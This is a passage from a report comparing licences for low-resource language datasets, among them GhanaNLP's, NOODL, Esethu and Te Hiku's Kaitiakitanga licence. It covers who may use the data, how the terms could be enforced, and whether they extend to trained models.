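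Other Creative Commons licences bar commercial use. Gyamfi, Azunre and colleagues (2026), in *GhanaNLP Parallel Corpora*, released 41,513 sentence pairs linking English with Twi, Fante, Ewe, Ga and Kusaal. They chose CC BY-NC-SA 4.0, which allows only non-commercial use and requires anyone who publishes an adapted version to use the same licence. They also added terms of their own:

- Researchers, nonprofits, governments and charities may use the data for public benefit.
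- Companies need written permission, which GhanaNLP decides on case by case.
- Nobody may use the data for military purposes.
- Users must keep the source information and may not remove cultural or dialect references.

The additions make the licence harder to interpret. A public university doing unpaid research for an army might comply with the standard licence and still break the military ban. Several of the people who made the corpora also have a conflict of interest, because they work for Khaya AI, which uses the data in its own translation service. Another translation company would have to ask a competitor for permission.

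GhanaNLP can also restrict only what it owns. Some of its sentences come from *Oliver Twist*, which is out of copyright, and others from Wikipedia, whose licence allows commercial use and requires adaptations to allow it too. The translations of Wikipedia sentences may therefore have to allow commercial use, unless single sentences are too short for copyright to apply.

### Terms that depend on where users live

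Okorie and Melissa Omino designed the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL), which gives better terms to users in developing countries. Tarkowski (2026) explains the reasoning in *NOODL. An experiment in equitable data licensing*. An open licence gives a researcher in Nairobi and a multinational company the same rights, but the company has far more money, computers and engineers. It can combine a dataset from Nairobi with others and launch a product before local developers finish theirs, which may leave them without a market.

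CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License* summarises the clauses. CIPIT is a Kenyan research centre on technology law that helped develop the licence.

- **Users in developing countries** may use, change and share the data free of charge, but may share it only within developing countries.
- **Users elsewhere** must pay the provider, or give it some other benefit, before they use the data.
- **Adapted versions** must carry the same licence or a compatible one.
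- **Exports** to richer countries require a check on where the recipient is.
- **Breach** ends the permission automatically, but a user who corrects the problem within 30 days gets it back.
- **A country that stops counting as developing** loses the better terms, with five years to adjust.

The better terms go to people who are both citizens and residents of a developing country. On a strict reading, neither a Kenyan doctoral student living in Berlin nor a German teacher living in Nairobi qualifies. CIPIT adds that the definition may extend to others, which allows sensible exceptions but makes the rule less predictable.

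People who use the NOODL licence describe it differently. *Mafoko* (2025), a collection of terminology in South African languages, describes an obligation for commercial users outside developing regions to reinvest. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), which released a Setswana dataset under NOODL, supports non-commercial research and asks commercial users to contact the creators. By CIPIT's account, though, a foreign university would owe something even for pure research. The licence also restricts commercial use to markets outside Africa or developing regions, according to CIPIT's summary, which is hard to reconcile with helping African companies. A careful user would have to check with the provider, which standard licences are meant to make unnecessary.

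Payments go to whoever provides the dataset, which may be a university. To help contributors get a share, the designers offer a "split sheet", on which everyone records what they did and agrees on percentages at the start. If 50 speakers equally shared 40% of a $10,000 payment, each would get $80. Without such an agreement, nothing in CIPIT's summary guarantees the speakers any money.

At least three projects have used the NOODL licence, including the Setswana corpus. *Mafoko* adopted it in 2025 and, according to CIPIT's *NOODL*, so did Maseno University in Kenya for datasets in Dholuo. Tarkowski's April 2026 description of NOODL as "a single license applied to a single dataset" was therefore an undercount. Tarkowski's assessment, written for the Mozilla Foundation, presents NOODL as an experiment even though Mozilla projects had supported the licence's development.

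*The Esethu Framework* (2025) lets researchers anywhere use the data, but among companies only African ones may use it freely. Marivate and colleagues report that revenue from the licence pays for more data and local jobs, so non-African companies can presumably buy access. Esethu's terms are better than NOODL's for a Norwegian linguist but worse for a Bolivian start-up. Esethu has been tried on a small scale so far. In Marivate and colleagues' comparison of South African speech datasets, it covers one collection, with nine hours of speech from eight people.

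### Guardians, contributors and gatekeepers

Te Hiku's Kaitiakitanga licence does not sort users by country. A *kaitiaki* is roughly a guardian, and Te Hiku, as guardian, decides who gets access according to *tikanga*, or Māori customs and protocols. It has separate versions for its products:

- **Rongo** is a pronunciation app that processes recordings on the user's phone. Users who choose to share recordings make Te Hiku Media the guardian of them and of the scores the app gave. Te Hiku may use them to improve its models and for Māori-led research, but only for purposes that fit its values and support te reo Māori.
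- **Papa Reo** is a speech-recognition service that other programs can use. Under Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, people may get access if their intentions fit Māori customs and values. The guardianship covers the data, the models trained on them and the tools built from both.
- **Kaituhi** transcribes recordings. Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License* leaves customers as guardians of whatever they upload, but forbids them to use the tool to build Māori datasets or language models. Otherwise, a company could have Te Hiku's own recogniser produce the transcripts for a competing one.

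Rongo's terms also cover the relationship between speakers and the organisation that keeps their recordings, which most data licences leave out. But the terms are less certain than those of CC BY or NOODL. Te Hiku Media calls the licence a work in progress, which it will change as it sees fit. This lets a guardian respond to unforeseen uses, but a developer who builds a product on the service cannot know what the rules will be next year. Other groups need Te Hiku's approval to reuse the text of the licence.

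Karya, an Indian organisation that pays people in rural areas to create data, focuses on paying them when the data is collected. In *ELR-1000*, Joshi, Gogoi and colleagues (2025) released 1,060 recipes in ten languages of eastern India under the Karya Public License. Contributors, nearly all of them women, gave informed consent and earned $8.68 per recipe, or about $9,200 for the whole collection. Most earned between $17.50 and $43.50 in total. Contributors have this money even if nobody buys a licence, which may suit them better than a share of licence fees that might never come. But a single payment doesn't give them a say in how their recipes are used later.

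The Mozilla Data Collective, cited by Olewale and colleagues, lets people who contribute datasets decide how others may license and use them. Common Voice, by contrast, requires everyone to accept CC0. A language council using the Collective could put a word list in the public domain and allow only non-commercial use of its stories. As with NOODL, though, the person who uploads a dataset may not be the person who speaks in it.

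Some platforms control access as well as use. According to Tarkowski, Hugging Face lets data holders register requests and monitor use without closing a dataset completely, and Harvard Law School's library is trying out gated access to public-domain material. Copyright gives the library no power over public-domain texts, so it can only set conditions for people who want to get the files from it. Responsible AI Licenses, proposed in 2018, instead ban particular harmful uses.

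The copyright in old archive recordings may belong to a collector or may have expired. Creative Commons and Local Contexts, an organisation that provides labels for Indigenous material, jointly published *Guidance for Indigenous Collections and Indigenous Data* (2024) to bring open licences into line with Indigenous data sovereignty. A community that does not hold the copyright in a recording can still use a label to tell users, for example, that a song belongs to a certain family. Labels describe a community's rules but do not oblige users to follow them.

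| Arrangement | Who may use the data without asking | Who must ask or pay | What users give back |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC0 | Everyone | Nobody | Nothing |
| CC BY 4.0 | Everyone | Nobody | Credit |
| GhanaNLP | Non-commercial users, except for military purposes | Companies | Credit, and adapted versions under the same licence |
| Esethu | Researchers and African companies | Other companies | Fees for new data and local jobs |
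| NOODL, as CIPIT describes it | Users in developing countries | Everyone else | Adapted versions under the same licence, plus payment or another benefit from users elsewhere |
| Kaitiakitanga | Nobody | Everyone | Use that fits Māori customs and values |

### Three requests for the same 50 hours

Suppose an organisation in Kenya has recorded and transcribed an hour of speech from each of 50 speakers of a local language. A nearby school wants a reading app, a German university wants to train and publish a speech recogniser, and a large American company wants to add the language to its voice assistant.

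Fifty hours would be useful to all three. Marivate and colleagues trained a version of Whisper on 50 hours of each of their seven languages, and the models got between 18% (Tshivenda) and 40% (isiXhosa) of words wrong. This accuracy would be poor for dictation, but probably good enough for searching an archive or making a first draft of a transcript.

| Who asks | CC BY 4.0 with a usage statement | NOODL, as CIPIT describes it | A guardianship licence like Te Hiku's |
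|---|---|---|---|
| School | Downloads the corpus | Uses it free of charge | Asks the guardian, who will probably agree |
| University | Downloads it and gives credit | First agrees on a payment or other benefit | Explains the project and accepts any conditions |
| Company | Downloads it, gives credit and pays nothing | First agrees on a payment or other benefit | Asks, and may get a refusal whatever it offers |

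The school may use the corpus under the first two licences, but it can do little with 50 hours of sound files without a developer. Under NOODL, a Kenyan developer could build the app without paying, but a volunteer in Germany would count as an outside user. A guardian that had already trained a recogniser could give the school access to that instead, which would be far more useful than the recordings.

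NOODL would not necessarily require the university to pay money. The university could instead train two Kenyan students or give the organisation the finished recogniser. It could publish its results but could not simply post the corpus online with the paper, so reviewers using the ACL's reproducibility scale might mark the paper down. The guardian could avoid sending the recordings abroad by letting the university run its program on a server in Kenya.

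The price the company will pay for a licence depends on how easily it can replace the corpus. If the language has a million speakers, the company can hire 50 others, and it will not pay much more for a licence than new recordings would cost. If the only fluent speakers are eight elders, the company cannot replace the corpus, and whoever controls their recordings can ask for much more. A licence therefore gives very small communities the strongest bargaining position, provided somebody can enforce it.

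The three licences also offer different protections if the company wants to imitate one of the 50 voices. Under CC BY, the usage statement includes a request not to. Under NOODL, the provider can write a ban into the agreement on payment. Under the third, a guardian can refuse to hand over the recordings, which is the only one of these protections that works before anyone has a copy.

### Whether anyone can enforce the terms

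No court appears to have ruled on the Kaitiakitanga licence, NOODL or Esethu, but courts have ruled on Creative Commons licences. In 2006 a Dutch court upheld the non-commercial licence on family photographs that a magazine had taken from Adam Curry's online album. In the American case *Great Minds v. FedEx Office* (2018), a publisher had released school materials under CC BY-NC-SA 4.0, the licence GhanaNLP uses. The appeal court found that a copy shop could charge schools for printing the materials because the schools' use was non-commercial. By similar reasoning, a charity might be able to pay a software company to work with GhanaNLP's data.

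Those cases were fairly simple because everyone could see the photographs and photocopies. A data provider has to show that a company trained a model on a particular corpus, but companies rarely publish a list of their training data. The provider must also own the rights, pay for a lawsuit and probably bring it in another country. Few language organisations could do all this for 50 hours of speech.

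Wiechetek and colleagues, the Sámi developers, consider Te Hiku's licence a good strategy but raise two practical objections, which together suggest that it would mostly stop people who respect it. Open-source developers cannot contact a small team every time they want to use something, and large companies that have already ignored copyright when taking data from the web are unlikely to care about a new licence.

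Te Hiku's experience supports the first objection. *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (Te Hiku Media, 2022) explains that Te Hiku is a small team and cannot answer every request, so it puts Indigenous communities and those who support them first. That priority is reasonable, but a student elsewhere may never get a reply. Standing permission for common harmless uses, such as teaching, would reduce requests without opening the data to companies.

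The evidence on whether companies respect access terms is mixed. Meta apparently ignored a religious publisher's terms when it built its synthetic voices. The companies that Te Hiku turned down accepted its refusal, or at least could not get round it, because Te Hiku had kept the recordings on its own systems. A licence probably also has some effect on companies whose lawyers check datasets before engineers use them, even if nobody sues.

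Control of the files matters more than the wording of the licence. Te Hiku can cut off a customer who misuses Papa Reo, because the service runs on its computers. NOODL's distinction between countries is much harder to enforce for *Mafoko*, which anyone can download from GitHub, Zenodo and Hugging Face. *Mafoko* put its data there to follow the FAIR principles, but nobody can tell from a public download whether the user is a student in Pretoria or a company in California. Requiring users to log in under their names and accept the terms would at least create a record of who had agreed to them.

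The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples supports Indigenous rights but creates no direct way to enforce them, as the University of Waikato's Te Kotahi Research Institute points out in its guidelines on intellectual property (TKRI, 2024). The institute also finds gaps in New Zealand's protection of Māori data and knowledge, and calls for reform of intellectual property law. Until the law changes, a community that doesn't own the copyright in its recordings has to rely on contracts, privacy law or the goodwill of whoever has the tapes.

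### Whether the terms bind a trained model

A company can profit from a corpus without sharing any of its recordings, by selling a model trained on it. Whether the licence covers the model depends partly on copyright law. The terms of Creative Commons licences apply only to uses that would otherwise need the owner's permission. If a country's law allows people to copy works for training without that permission, a developer there does not even have to give credit.

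The law differs between countries. A 2019 European Union directive lets research organisations copy material for text and data mining if they have lawful access to it, and a contract cannot remove that right. The German university in the example might therefore be free to train its recogniser on the corpus, whatever the licence said about training, but only once it had obtained the corpus lawfully. In the United States, companies argue that training is fair use, and some early court decisions accepted that argument while others rejected it.

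NOODL has a similar weakness. CIPIT defines adapted material as something derived from the data and modified in a way that needs the provider's permission. If training needs no permission, a model is not adapted material, and its maker does not have to share it under the same terms. Outside users' duty to pay before using the data seems more secure, because it does not depend on what they make. But enforcing it still requires a copyright claim or evidence that the user accepted the terms as a contract.

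Software developers faced a similar problem years ago. Some open-source licences require people who distribute a modified program to share their changes, but companies found that they could avoid this by running the program on their own servers instead of distributing it. Tarkowski describes how the Affero licence closed this gap by extending the requirement to programs that people use over a network. A data licence could likewise name trained models explicitly and require makers who offer them as a service to share the models or provide access to them.

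Te Hiku's Papa Reo licence covers models derived from its data. This makes Te Hiku's claim clear, but the licence alone cannot bind someone who trained on a leaked copy and never agreed to its terms. A signed contract is stronger against whoever signed it, and can require a company to return a copy of the model, ask again before using it in a new product, or delete the model if the speakers withdraw. An organisation with a few important partners may therefore get more from individual contracts than from a public licence.

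The Sámi developers avoid much of this problem by keeping copyrighted texts closed and giving away the tools. Moshagen and colleagues, who discuss the shortcomings of existing software and data licences, based the tools on linguistic description rather than machine learning. Grammar rules don't contain the novels and newspapers the developers consulted, so publishing the rules doesn't put those texts at risk. The same arrangement would be less safe for a neural speech synthesiser, which can reproduce the voice of the speaker it was trained on.

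### What restriction costs other researchers

Restrictions can prevent researchers from combining small datasets. When Marivate and colleagues increased their isiXhosa training data from 50 hours to 250, the error rate fell from 39.6% to 24.2%. Suppose five projects each have 50 hours of a language. If one uses NOODL and another uses GhanaNLP's licence, each licence requires any combined version to carry that licence's terms, so nobody can publish the whole collection without special permission. Somebody with access to all five could still train on them privately, but a large company can negotiate five agreements more easily than a student can.

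Researchers who cannot get recent data may have to rely on older collections. Marivate and colleagues tested a model trained on NCHLT, an older, openly licensed South African corpus of people reading aloud. The model got 14% of words wrong on NCHLT's test set but 71% wrong on recordings from *Swivuriso*. A model trained on *Swivuriso* got 24% wrong on the *Swivuriso* test set and 29% wrong on NCHLT's. The *Swivuriso* recordings include spontaneous speech, so they are closer to what a health service or farmers' helpline would deal with.

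Open data also lets people improve a company's model. The version of Whisper that Marivate and colleagues tested had an error rate of 223% for Setswana, which is possible because it added many words that nobody had spoken. After further training on *Swivuriso*, the rate was 13%. Any university with suitable computers can now repeat this without asking OpenAI or the makers of the dataset. But OpenAI can use the same recordings, which is what the designers of NOODL object to.

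Marivate and colleagues acknowledge that restricted datasets are especially hard for researchers in low- and middle-income countries to get. A permission system favours people who have institutional letterhead, good English and a colleague who knows the data holder. NOODL charges these researchers nothing, but it is less helpful when they work with people abroad. A Ugandan researcher who corrects a Kenyan dataset cannot simply post the new version online, and a European partner has to agree on a payment or benefit before using it. Some partners will choose a language whose data comes with fewer formalities.

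Researchers in poorer countries may still gain overall if the restriction gives local developers time to build something. South Africa has such developers, including Lelapa AI, which Marivate co-founded and which could benefit from terms that favour African firms. But if a language has no local developers, keeping foreign companies out may leave its speakers with no product.

If the main worry is that foreign companies will reach the market first, a temporary restriction would have fewer drawbacks than a permanent one. A provider could reserve commercial use of a word list or a set of news recordings for local firms for three years, then switch to CC BY. This would not suit an elder's life story or a ceremonial song, because the reasons for restricting those would still apply after three years.
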